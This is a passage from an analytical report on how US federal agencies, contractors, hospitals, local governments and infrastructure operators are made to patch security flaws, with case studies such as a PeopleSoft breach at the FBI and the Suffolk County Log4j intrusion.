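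There is no evidence yet of how many providers have kept the promise. They could adopt the rules voluntarily from 4 July, according to FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026). On 10 November, less than four weeks before the deadline, FedRAMP announced that it would use its next inbox test to check providers' progress.

Companies that advise cloud providers have criticised the pace more than the aim. Lunato and Hughes, writing for the cloud company Knox Systems, noted that FedRAMP had earlier promised to make the change slowly and gently. Hughes had recommended sorting flaws by risk years before. Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers* reports a sharper worry, that providers will race to satisfy the reporting rules without becoming much safer. Both companies sell services in this market and benefit from a hard deadline, so their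 doubts deserve some weight.

The worry is reasonable, because providers can automate reporting more easily than repairs. In 2025, agencies had marked Cisco firewalls as "patched" when they were still vulnerable, and a provider under pressure to produce figures could make the same mistake faster. FedRAMP would need to check some reports against the software versions that providers run.

### Defence contractors

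The Defense Department has gone furthest in checking companies before it buys from them. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors' own systems that hold sensitive defence information, which CISA's directives leave out. A company at the middle level must meet 110 security requirements from a NIST standard and pass the relevant ones on to its subcontractors. Under the department's 2025 schedule, companies mostly assessed themselves at first. Outside assessors were to take over for many contracts from November 2026, and the scheme was to cover nearly all contracts by November 2028.

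The case for outside assessors is strong. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced a $4.6 million settlement with MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts. The company had told the Defense Department that it scored 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant it later hired put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report.

CMMC does much less to speed up repairs. The standard requires companies to correct flaws "in a timely manner" but lets each company define what that means, so a company that follows its own 30-day policy can pass. The certificate lasts three years, and the company must affirm each year that it still complies. An assessor can therefore confirm that the company had a working process on the day of the visit, but not whether it installed last week's patch.

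### Fraud cases

Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from a company that misrepresents its security to win or keep government work. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, which gives employees a reason to report what an auditor might miss. The MORSECORP case began with such a suit.

On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department also announced that a grand jury had indicted a former senior manager at a government contractor for wire fraud, major government fraud and obstructing a federal audit. The alleged conduct appears to date from her time managing cloud services at Accenture, according to Foley's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud*. Prosecutors allege that she claimed the platform met FedRAMP's highest security level despite repeated warnings that it lacked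 required access controls, logging and monitoring. At least six agencies used it, including the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. She is also accused of telling staff to hide the platform's true state from assessors in 2020 and 2021. The indictment does not itself prove these allegations.

The indictment does not depend on a data breach, because prosecutors can act against a false statement about security before anyone exploits the weakness. CISA can't take such action against a company at all. If the allegations are true, they also show a limit of certification, since the manager hid serious flaws from assessors who examined the platform two years in a row.

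But fraud law punishes deception, so a contractor who admits to being three months behind on patches may lose the contract but has not committed fraud. The cases also take years. The alleged obstruction took place in 2020 and 2021, and the charges came at the end of 2025. The threat of a fraud case may make companies more careful about what they sign, but it does little to get a particular server patched quickly.

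### The missed patch at the FBI

In September 2026 a criminal group called ShinyHunters defaced an FBI jobs website and claimed to have stolen data on the bureau's staff. It gave reporters samples covering 5,000 people, and several news outlets confirmed that the data were genuine. According to *ShinyHunters exploiting workarounds for Oracle PeopleSoft bug, Mandiant warns* (Greig, 2026), the samples included medical records and details of secretive FBI units. Senior officials told employees that the bureau was assuming the hackers were taking everyone's personal information.

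On 5 October the FBI removed a contractor who, according to its cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, had "failed to implement a security patch explicitly issued to secure the platform". Leatherman did not name the platform or the company that managed it. Two sources told Reuters that the platform was PeopleSoft, Oracle's software for managing staff and finances, and that Accenture managed it (Winter and Satter, 2026, *Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say*). Accenture said it was proud to support the FBI and did not answer questions about the patch.

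The hackers, however, said they had used a zero-day in PeopleSoft, as *ShinyHunters Claims FBI Hack Via PeopleSoft Zero Day* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 23 September. If so, there was no patch to miss. Both sides benefit from their version, since a zero-day makes the hackers look skilful and a careless contractor makes the FBI look less negligent. But on 25 September Mandiant reported that the group was again attacking a PeopleSoft flaw that Oracle had disclosed in June, which fits the FBI's account better.

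The flaw let an outsider take over a PeopleSoft server without a password, and Oracle rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. Neither the FBI nor Reuters' sources identified the missed patch, so the link to this flaw is an inference, though the dates for the flaw are well documented.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | First known attacks on PeopleSoft, by ShinyHunters |
| 10 June | Oracle discloses the flaw; CISA issues Directive 26-04 |
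| 12 June | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV list |
| 15 June | Repairs due at federal agencies |
| By 23 September | ShinyHunters claims the FBI break-in |
| 25 September | Mandiant reports a new wave of attacks through the same flaw |
| 5 October | The FBI removes the contractor |

CISA's directive probably covered the FBI's platform. The FBI is part of the Justice Department, a civilian agency, and an ordinary personnel system doesn't count as a national security system. The FBI's intelligence branches belong to the intelligence community, some of whose systems are exempt. Someone could argue that the platform was exempt too, because the stolen data included details about secret units. But that would be an odd argument for a jobs website, and it would matter only if an agency had made it before the breach.

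If the directive applied, the due date had passed 100 days before the hackers' claim became news. The KEV entry, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-35273* (2026), cites Directive 26-04, and CISA rated the flaw as automatable with total impact. For such a flaw, the directive's table gives agencies three days to patch and requires forensic triage, even on an internal server. But one field in the same entry marks triage as not required. An agency that relied on that field could have patched on time and still missed an intruder who got in during the two weeks before Oracle's disclosure.

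The patch's release date is less clear. Greig dates it to 10 June, the day of Oracle's alert. However, CyberScoop reported at the time that Oracle had recommended steps to block the attack but had not released a patch. Tenable's *Oracle June 2026 Critical Security Patch Update Addresses 243 CVEs* lists the flaw among those fixed in Oracle's June update. Either way, the patch came out more than two months before the break-in became public.

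Under the KEV entry, agencies were to "apply mitigations in accordance with vendor instructions". Oracle's instructions were to switch off or remove the vulnerable component or, failing that, to block outside access to it, according to Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Oracle PeopleSoft Enterprise PeopleTools flaw*. A contractor could have done one of these by 15 June, reported the job finished and never returned to install the patch. Mandiant found that in September ShinyHunters adapted its attack to the published advice and targeted organisations that had used workarounds without patching. The group put web shells on dozens of systems around the world.

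Nobody has said whether this happened at the FBI, and the contractor may have done nothing. Either way, the September attacks show the danger of treating a mitigation as a complete fix. CISA accepted mitigations only as a temporary measure during the Log4j emergency, but FedRAMP's new rules let providers stop at a mitigation in more cases.

It is also unclear why the server wasn't patched by CISA's due date. The FBI may not have told Accenture about the date, the contract may not have required the company to meet it, or the right person may have received the message and not acted on it. Leatherman's statement points to the last of these, but it came from the FBI, which was the customer, and it doesn't explain why nobody there noticed for three months that the patch was missing. CISA's external scans could have caught the problem only if the agency had been given the site's address, a step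 agencies can easily overlook when a company hosts the site. No source links the platform to the Accenture cloud service that failed FedRAMP's July test, or shows whether the platform was a certified cloud service.

The only known penalty so far was imposed on one person. CISA can't fine the FBI or Accenture, and there is little basis for a fraud case unless someone falsely certified that the system was patched. The FBI could take action against Accenture under the contract, but it has not said whether it will.

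Faster attackers don't explain this breach. Even in 2018–19, when the average time to exploit measured by Mandiant was 63 days, a server left unpatched from 10 June would on average have come under attack by mid-August.

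## Hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs about 170 medical centres, must follow all of CISA's emergency directives because it is a federal civilian agency. Most other American hospitals belong to charities, companies or local governments, and CISA can only send them warnings. Other authorities have power over these hospitals or the equipment they use, but no federal rule yet requires the hospitals to install a patch within a fixed number of days.

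### Who can order a hospital to fix a flaw

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has the broadest power. It enforces the Security Rule, which it issued in 2003 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule requires health-care providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them to protect electronic patient data. A hospital must analyse the risks to its records and reduce them to a "reasonable and appropriate" level. HHS expects this to include patching.

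HHS's Office for Civil Rights often acts only after something has gone wrong. In July 2024 it announced a $950,000 settlement with a health system hit by ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. Investigators found signs that the health system had not properly analysed its risks or planned for such an emergency, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). In June 2026 the office settled another ransomware investigation with the employee health plans of Spencer Gifts, a retail chain (HHS, 2026). A settlement may push other organisations to prepare, but it comes too late to get a particular server patched before it is attacked.

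Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has more leverage over hospitals because they must meet its conditions of participation to receive its payments. The conditions require an emergency plan, but HHS's inspector general found in 2021 that Medicare's inspection rules did not cover the security of networked medical devices. The conditions still set no patching standard when HHS proposed its HIPAA changes in January 2025. Few hospitals could survive the ultimate penalty, expulsion from Medicare, so the threat is credible for years of neglect but not for a single late patch.

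The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the makers of medical devices. Since March 2023, a company seeking approval for a new device that can connect to the internet has had to show how it will find and fix flaws after the sale, and to supply a list of the device's software components. The FDA can refuse to authorise a device without these. It can't order a hospital to install the company's patches, and the requirements don't apply to devices authorised earlier.

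States license hospitals and can set conditions of their own, as New York has done for cybersecurity.

### Fifteen days for critical flaws

In January 2025 HHS proposed adding deadlines for fixing security risks to the HIPAA Security Rule. A hospital would have 15 days to address a critical risk and 30 days to address a high one, counted from when it identified the need to act or, if no patch existed then, from the patch's release. Hospitals would set their own deadlines for other risks.

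The proposal had two exceptions, for flaws with no patch and for patches that would harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of patient records. A hospital could use the second if its own tests, or reports from government or other experts, showed that a patch caused problems. It would have to document the exception at the time and protect the system in another way until a safe patch was available.

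These limits are much looser than those in Directive 26-04, which gives agencies three days to fix the worst flaws on exposed machines. In the GeoServer case, attackers entered one of the agency's servers 11 days after the flaw became public and another after 24 days. A 15-day limit counted from disclosure would have come too late for the first server but in time for the second.

The limit would often start after a flaw is disclosed, because it depends on when the hospital notices the flaw. HHS also proposed that hospitals scan for flaws at least every six months and monitor reliable sources for new ones. A hospital that relied only on scans every six months would learn of a new flaw an average of three months after its disclosure.

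Hospitals would also rate the risks themselves. HHS suggested that a flaw letting an outsider run code on a networked device without logging in would probably count as high or critical. A hospital that rated it high would have 15 more days to fix it than one that rated it critical, which creates a temptation to choose the lower rating. CISA avoids some of this temptation by publishing its own ratings for agencies to use.

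### Costs, objections and delay

HHS estimated that the whole proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, across all affected organisations. Its ten categories of cost included compliance audits, stronger logins and dividing networks into separate parts, but not faster patching. The estimate therefore probably leaves out much of what a patch deadline would cost a hospital, such as technicians' overtime and scanner downtime. HHS described many of its changes as clarifications of existing duties, which may explain the omission. It also couldn't estimate the cost of protecting old medical devices, because it had no reliable data on how many are in use.

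The estimate of benefits is incomplete too. HHS calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it cut the number of people affected by data breaches by 7% to 16%. That calculation leaves out the harm to patients when an attack disrupts their treatment.

Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the overhaul. CHIME, an association of health-care technology executives, had warned that the changes would burden hospitals financially, according to Digital Health Insights' *HHS pushes sweeping HIPAA Security Rule update to 2027* (2026). The federal government offers no money for complying with HIPAA, so hospitals would have to pay for the changes themselves.

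Industry groups also called the compliance deadline unworkable, HIPAA Journal reported. Organisations would have had 240 days from the final rule's publication to comply. That is short for a hospital that would have to replace equipment. By comparison, CISA's February 2026 directive gives federal agencies 12 to 24 months to deal with unsupported edge devices. HIT Consultant reported that life insurers asked HHS to reconsider its fixed time periods, and that security specialists thought HHS had underestimated the work of testing systems.

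The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health records, objected in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that parts of the proposal were vague because they would require encryption and passwords to follow "authoritative" or "prevailing" standards without naming any. The association wants HHS to name its own programme of voluntary health-care security practices, but that programme has published nothing new since 2024. The proposal is clearer about patch deadlines, which include one of 15 days.

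HHS had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026, but it moved the date to July 2027 and changed the rule's status from "final rule stage" to "long-term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, explained that agencies use "long-term actions" for rules on which they expect no action within 12 months. Neither date binds HHS. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, thinks HHS is much more likely to issue a materially revised rule in July 2027 than to adopt the original text. The existing Security Rule stays in force in the meantime, as HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms.

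### New York's hospital rule

New York's health department published its own rule on 2 October 2024. From that day, the rule required all general hospitals licensed by the state to report cybersecurity incidents, including some that begin at a supplier, within 72 hours, according to Data Protection Report's *New York hospitals have new cybersecurity requirements* (2024). A 2023 draft had allowed only two hours, as Appel (2023) reported. The department relied on its existing power to regulate hospitals rather than a new law, according to the notice reproduced in the New York State Dental Association's *Lance's Corner* (2024).

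The other requirements took effect a year later. Each hospital must have a security programme based on an assessment of its risks, according to Nixon Peabody's *New York cybersecurity regulations for general hospitals take effect October 2, 2025* (2025). It must also appoint a chief information security officer, scan and test its systems regularly, keep audit trails and require multi-factor authentication on external-facing systems. The rule requires hospitals to look for flaws but sets no fixed deadline for repairing them.

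The New York regulation also specifies no penalties, according to Healthcare Innovation's *N.Y. Hospital Cybersecurity Regulations Go Into Effect Oct. 2* (2025), although the state could presumably enforce it through its general powers over the hospitals it licenses. Fourteen months after the main deadline, there is apparently no public count of how many hospitals comply, nor any evidence that they patch faster. The incident reports could eventually help, but a fall in reported incidents might mean better security or worse reporting.

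### Why hospital repairs are slow

Medical equipment often stays in use after support for its software ends. Suppose a hospital bought a scanner in 2014 that ran Windows 7 and expected to use it for 15 years. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 7 in January 2020, so the scanner would go without routine security updates for its last nine years unless its maker arranged something else.

Even when a patch exists, a hospital often can't install it until the device's maker has checked that the device still works safely. An update that changes how an infusion pump measures a dose could kill someone. Some devices belong to a supplier, and only its technicians can access them. HHS advises hospitals to limit these devices' access to the network or disconnect them from it.

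Hospitals also find it hard to take equipment out of use. HHS recognises that some systems have to run continuously and are never patched in their lifetime. A hospital with two CT scanners can update one while using the other, but a small hospital with one may have to send emergency patients elsewhere until the work is done.

As a result, many medical devices probably run with known flaws, though it is hard to say how many because HHS lacks data on old devices. Hospitals also run specialised software that few outsiders examine, such as MONAI Label, the image-labelling tool in which AI agents found a zero-day in September 2026.

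Small hospitals have few people to do this work. HHS values an information security analyst's time at about $120 an hour, including benefits and overheads, or roughly $250,000 a year. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes at least 4.2 full-time staff and costs more than $1 million a year. Complying with New York's rule would cost an estimated $50,000 to $200,000 for a hospital with fewer than 10 beds and up to $2 million for large ones, according to NetSec.News' *New York’s New Cybersecurity Rules for General Hospitals*. At HHS's rate, $200,000 wouldn't pay for one analyst for a full year.

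Staff shortages also affect larger hospitals. *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) reported that security teams across the health sector lack the staff to monitor the AI tools their organisations are adopting.

### What ransomware does to patients

When ransomware locks a hospital's records, staff go back to paper, lose access to test results and send ambulances elsewhere. If an attack raised deaths among patients already in hospital from 3 in 100 to 4 in 100, a hospital with 200 such patients would expect about two extra deaths.

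The rates are invented, but they show how hard such harm would be to spot, since two extra deaths at one hospital could easily be due to chance. A count of deaths inside the hospital would also leave out people who died because an ambulance took longer to reach another hospital.

Neighbouring hospitals can also suffer, because they take the patients the attacked hospital turns away. The effects of an attack on a shared service can spread further. HHS noted that a 2021 attack on cancer services, which targeted data stored in the cloud, affected patients in several states.

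These risks strengthen the case for requiring hospitals to repair flaws, because one hospital's neglect can hurt another's patients. They don't show that patch deadlines would prevent most attacks. In February 2024 criminals crippled Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system. A patch would not have stopped them, because they logged in with stolen credentials to a portal that didn't require a second proof of identity.

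### Could federal deadlines work in hospitals?

A hospital and a federal agency would start from different positions if they faced the same three-day order.

| | Federal civilian agency | Hospital outside the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Required, with shared monitoring tools, but often incomplete | Needed for risk analysis, with no shared monitoring system |
| Money | Congress funds it | Mostly payments for treating patients |
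| Staff | Can ask CISA for help with a directive | Often depends on suppliers |
| Legal duty | Fixed deadlines but no fines | Possible fines but no fixed deadlines |

Hospitals appear poorly prepared despite the threat of fines. HHS audited 166 health-care providers, insurers and similar bodies in 2016 and 2017 and found that only 14% were substantially meeting their duty to analyse risks. That analysis depends on knowing which systems hold patient data, so many of those audited probably lacked the inventory needed to fix systems quickly. The audits are old, and they covered only a tiny share of the organisations under HIPAA, so most had little reason to expect one.

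Fixed deadlines haven't solved the problem at the Department of Veterans Affairs either, judging by its fiscal year 2025 audit, although the audit's finding on vulnerabilities doesn't single out its hospitals. The department has a large central technology staff, which a rural hospital lacks. A small hospital ordered to patch or disconnect systems within three days would probably disconnect them, so the order itself could harm patients.

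Supporters of mandates reply that the government could pay for the work. In September 2026 Democratic senators reintroduced a bill that would replace voluntary standards with enforceable ones and give hospitals $1.3 billion (Muoio, 2026, *Democratic senators reintroduce bill outlining stiffer cybersecurity standards*). Shared equally among roughly 6,000 hospitals, that is a little over $200,000 each, again less than one analyst costs for a year. The money would go further if hospitals pooled it, since five of them could pay for one round-the-clock team for a year.

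When New York planned funding for its rule, Hallisey (2024), of the state's hospital association, asked for a significant part to cover running costs, because new security systems "do not bring value without ongoing staff and vendor support". Some help is also arriving without a mandate, such as New York's federally funded rural health programme, which includes protecting health facilities from cyberattacks (*New York outlines rural primary care and cybersecurity investments*, 2026). Nobody appears to have measured whether this funding shortens repair times.

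A deadline for device makers would avoid some of these difficulties. A company can test a patch once on behalf of all the hospitals that use its scanner, and hospitals can't install a patch that the maker hasn't finished. The FDA's powers over new devices already put some of this responsibility on makers, but they will take a long time to have their full effect. If devices last 15 years and hospitals replace them at an even rate, only about a quarter will have been replaced since March 2023, and some of the replacements are models that the FDA authorised before the law took effect. For devices that the law doesn't cover, a hospital's best protection is often to put them on a separate part of the network.

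## States, counties and towns

CISA can't order a town to fix a security flaw, and Congress would have trouble giving it that power. Hospitals outside the federal government are exempt from CISA's directives only because Congress has chosen not to include them. State and local governments also have a constitutional defense against such orders, based on how the Supreme Court has interpreted the Constitution since the 1990s.

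### The constitutional limit

In *New York v. United States* (1992) the Court reviewed a law meant to make states find disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste. A state that failed had to either regulate the waste as Congress directed or take ownership of it. The Court struck down that requirement because both options amounted to a federal command to a state government. *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to individual officials. Congress had told local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of gun buyers until a federal system was ready, and the Court held 5–4 that Congress could not conscript them.

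A CISA directive addressed to counties would look a lot like the order in *Printz*, since it would require local officers to do a specific task for a federal programme by a federal deadline. Urgency would probably not make it constitutional. The government argued in *Printz* that the background checks were a small and temporary burden, and the majority refused to weigh the burden at all.

A decent counterargument is that the sheriffs had to act on members of the public, whereas a county that patches its own email server is only looking after its own property. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court unanimously upheld a federal law that limits how states disclose drivers' personal data, because the law regulated states as owners of databases and also covered private resellers. A repair deadline for everyone who runs a certain kind of system, public or private, would therefore be much easier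 to defend constitutionally than an order to governments alone. The HIPAA Security Rule already works this way, giving county hospitals the same duties as private ones.

*Printz* also left open whether Congress may require states only to hand over information, and Congress has been cautious even about that. Under the *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022*, CISA can question an organisation that fails to report an attack, issue a subpoena if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, and ask the Attorney General to enforce the subpoena in court. These powers do not apply to state, local, tribal or territorial governments.

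### Grants with conditions

Congress can also pay states to do what it can't order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Court let it withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The conditions must be clear in advance, related to the purpose of the money, and not coercive. In 2012 the Court ruled that Congress had coerced states by threatening to withhold all their Medicaid money, which pays for poor people's health care, unless they expanded the programme.

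The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program is the natural place for a patching condition. Congress created it in 2021 with $1 billion over four years, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo). Quinlan (2026) reported in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* that participating states must direct 80% of the money to services for local governments. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, counting school boards and special districts, so an equal split of that share would give each about $2,200 a year. Courts are unlikely to find so small a grant coercive, but a town that disliked a three-day patching deadline could also easily do without the money.

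Grant conditions are legally riskier when they stray from the grant's purpose. In August 2026 four local governments sued the Department of Homeland Security for tying counterterrorism grants to election security measures (Teale 2026, *Counties and cities sue over counterterrorism grant rule changes*). They argue that this is unconstitutional because states run elections. A rule requiring governments to patch the systems they buy with cybersecurity grants would be easier to defend.

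FEMA, which administers the cybersecurity grants with CISA, no longer requires recipients to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a self-assessment, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). It may require a different self-assessment later. Self-assessments are weak evidence, but the review gave thousands of governments the same questions every year.

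The programme has lapsed. It expired at the end of September 2025, and the deal that reopened the federal government that autumn temporarily revived it, according to Route Fifty's *House votes to reup cyber grant program* (2025). Washington State's technology agency, WaTech, wrote in *Renewed funding for state and local cybersecurity advances in Congress* that it expected the revival to end in January 2026. The House passed a bill in November 2025 to fund the grants through 2033, but it stalled in the Senate. In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million to cover a single year, but Congress had still not renewed the programme by September.

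In November, technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to extend the cybersecurity grants. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that they now cite faster, AI-powered attacks on smaller governments as a reason. Their chances improved that month when Democrats won both chambers. Bennie Thompson, who is in line to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, told Starks that extending the grants would be a priority (*What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, 2026).

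Supporters credit the grants with raising minimum standards in local government. They may well be right, but most of them receive the money or represent those who do, and none offers figures on how quickly anyone repairs flaws. The funding also stops and starts. StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026) lists unreliable funding among the main worries of state technology chiefs. A county can buy a scanner with one year's grant, but hiring someone to act on the results is risky when the grant may not be renewed.

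### The shared centre loses its subsidy

For more than 20 years the federal government paid for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the Center for Internet Security runs for state and local governments. Membership was free. The centre warns members about attacks, shares the technical traces that intruders leave, and monitors some members' networks with nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors.

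The government announced a $10 million cut to the cyber information-sharing centre in March 2025, and the remaining money ran out at the end of September, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). The centre then had to charge fees. Cybersecurity Dive reported that its membership fell by about 70%, from 18,574 on the day the funding ended to 5,618 in June 2026. The number of member states and territories fell from 56 to 23. The $10 million was about $540 for each of the original members.

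The 70% figure probably overstates the loss of protection, because some of the governments that left had hardly used the services, and the centre dropped those governments first. Kentucky left because it judged that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". But Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost what its technology agency called "a shared operating picture". Local governments that leave may also find cyber insurance harder to afford, because insurers consider membership.

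Fifteen states now pay for all their localities to belong, and those states account for 2,895 of the remaining members, just over half. Small towns are evidently much more likely to keep even a cheap service when someone else pays for it.

CISA said it had moved to a new model of support, which *CISA Strengthens Commitment to SLTT Governments* describes as access to federal grants, free tools and expert advice. The main grant programme on that list expired in the same week as the centre's funding. FEMA also barred governments at first from spending grant money on the centre's services. In July 2026 it clarified that they could buy individual services, but not memberships that bundle services into one fee. The Center for Internet Security, which runs the centre, has advertised in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that grants can pay for membership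 as well, so a town would be wise to check before signing. A Senate bill would restore the centre's federal funding, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026).

### Warnings that nobody has to obey

CISA's scanners can examine a town's internet-facing machines as easily as a federal agency's, and any organisation can sign up for free. By 2024, more than 7,600 organisations across all sectors had done so. Even if all of them had been local governments, fewer than one in ten local governments would have been enrolled.

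A separate programme reaches organisations that never signed up with CISA. The 2022 reporting law required CISA to warn owners of systems with flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use. The programme began on 30 January 2023, and CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)* describes the procedure. CISA finds exposed devices by scanning enrolled organisations and by using public and commercial data for everyone else. It then has to identify each device's owner. Enrolled organisations have already given CISA a contact. For others, CISA can subpoena an internet provider for the name of the customer behind an address, so the programme involves some compulsion, though not of the owner.

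A member of CISA's regional staff then telephones or emails the owner. The notice gives the device's make, model and internet address, and explains how CISA detected the flaw and how to fix it. The owner is not required to act. CISA later rescans the device to see whether the flaw is still visible. CyberScoop reported that by 2024 the programme also covered flaws on the KEV list and common configuration mistakes.

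In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 notices, and owners patched, shielded or took offline 852 of the devices, or 49%, according to Radesky, Kennelley and Marquardt in *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities*. The largest group, 641 notices, went to "government facilities", which include states, local governments, schools, universities and federal agencies. Another 440 went to health care. Radesky and her colleagues, who worked on the programme at CISA, did not give the 49% figure by sector, so towns may have done better or worse than hospitals.

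Federal agencies under the 2015 directive fixed 69% of their critical flaws within 30 days, while the warned owners fixed 49% over a period that CISA did not state. From these figures, orders seem to work better than advice, but the comparison is rough. Agencies have larger technology staffs than most towns and had received weekly scan reports for years. The flaws were also different, and some of the warned owners were federal agencies.

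### What the 49% can't show

CISA did not publish a comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of the 852 owners would have acted without a warning. Without warnings, owners working at the pace of Verizon's 43-day median would have fixed 49% of the devices after about 42 days. If CISA rescanned an average of six weeks after its notices, the warnings might have had no effect.

They probably achieved more than that. CISA found these devices because their owners had not yet fixed them, often long after a patch came out, and such owners tend to be slower than average. But a device can also vanish from a scan because it broke or its address changed, and CISA could have counted that as a repair.

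After Heartbleed became public in 2014, a team led from the University of Michigan tested the effect of warnings by randomly splitting the owners of vulnerable machines into two groups and warning one group more than a week before the other. When the second group was warned, about 39.5% of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the second. The warning therefore raised the patching rate by about 13 percentage points. Most of the warned owners had not patched by then, and most of those who had would have done so anyway.

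CISA's notices are more personal than a mass email, so they may work better. CISA could test this cheaply, because its regional staff can't call everyone on the same day and some owners already have to wait. If it called owners in random order and scanned all the devices halfway through, comparing the owners already called with those still waiting would show how much the calls help. The owners called last would be no worse off on average than they are now.

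The same problem affects CISA's claim that organisations in its free scanning service typically cut their "risk and exposure" by 40% within a year. Organisations that volunteer for scanning have already decided to do something about their flaws.

### Fewer people to make the calls

By late 2026, CISA was trying to rebuild after losing nearly a third of its staff. In September it ended six free assessments for critical infrastructure operators because of its workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). Healey (2026) argues in *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments* that something better has to replace them. CISA has also begun a year-long review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

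Automatic scans need few people, so the cuts may have spared them. The later steps of finding an owner and persuading them to act depend on regional staff and on whether a county clerk recognises the caller's name. In June Senator Mark Warner asked CISA whether the cuts had weakened that regional support (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). Election offices had been among CISA's closest local partners, and almost 1,000 election bodies were getting its weekly scan reports by 2024, according to CISA. Before the 2026 midterms some election officials said that renewed federal help had come too late, and that the cuts had damaged relationships and left smaller places with fewer resources (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*). CISA says it regularly gives state and local partners intelligence, expertise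 and free tools.

AI is finding more flaws for local governments to patch, which increases their need for help. In *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026), experts say that state and local governments should start treating outages as a "new normal".

### Orders from the state capital

The *Printz* rule limits Congress and doesn't stop a state from giving orders to its own counties and towns. Local governments get their powers from the state, which can generally direct them, although some state constitutions guarantee cities a degree of self-rule or restrict unfunded mandates. Several legislatures have used their authority over local governments to address cybersecurity.

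| State and year of law | Time a local government has to report an attack | Other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2022 | 12 hours for ransomware, 48 hours for other serious incidents | Adopt security standards by January 2025 at the latest; pay no ransoms |
| New York, 2025 | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Train staff every year |
| Ohio, 2025 | 7 days | Adopt a security programme; hold a public vote before paying a ransom |

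None of these laws gives a town a fixed number of days to install a patch. Under reporting rules, a state learns about flaws that attackers have already used, which can help it warn other towns, but local staff still have to make the repairs. The three states do not appear to have published repair times from before and after their laws, so it is unclear whether the duty to adopt standards has sped up repairs. The reports could answer part of that question in a few years if states recorded which flaw let the intruder in and how long a patch had been available.

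A state may do more for its localities by buying them services than by ordering them to act. If the state pays for scanning or monitoring, towns don't each have to find the money and a specialist, as they would under a mandate alone. But a state can stop paying, as Washington did.

### Suffolk County

According to an investigation by Suffolk County, New York, intruders used the Log4j flaw to enter the county clerk's systems on 19 December 2021, nine days after Apache released its first fix. They stayed in the network until 8 September 2022, when the county discovered a ransomware attack and took its systems offline. Emergency dispatchers had to write down calls by hand, and property sales stalled because buyers could not check the county's land records.

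CISA issued its Log4j order two days before the intruders arrived. A county that voluntarily followed the order and finished its repairs on the deadline, 23 December, would have been four days too late to keep them out. The order also called for continued searches for intruders. That might have helped Suffolk more, because the county would have had more than eight months to find them before they did the most damage.

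## Power, pipelines and water

CISA can't order a power company, a pipeline operator or a water utility to fix a flaw, but other federal bodies can issue orders to some of them. Power companies must follow mandatory standards backed by fines, and pipeline operators have received emergency orders much like CISA's. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to use state inspectors to regulate water utilities' cybersecurity, but gave up after seven months.

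### Why control systems are hard to patch

All three industries depend on operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment. One example is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that starts a pump or opens a valve when a sensor reading reaches a set level. Restarting a controller to install a patch may stop the pump, so operators usually wait until the equipment is shut down for maintenance.

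If a plant shuts down every 18 months, a patch released at a random time would come an average of nine months before the next shutdown. The chance that the shutdown comes within three days, the shortest deadline CISA sets for federal agencies, is about one in 180.

Controllers also stay in use for decades, often longer than their makers support them. Many older models carry out any command that reaches them over the network, because their designers assumed only trusted staff could connect. Patches will not correct this, since the controllers are working as designed.

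Operators therefore prefer to isolate control systems from office networks and the internet so that attackers can't reach the flaws. For similar reasons, CISA's June 2026 directive gives agencies longer to fix many flaws on internal machines than on exposed ones.

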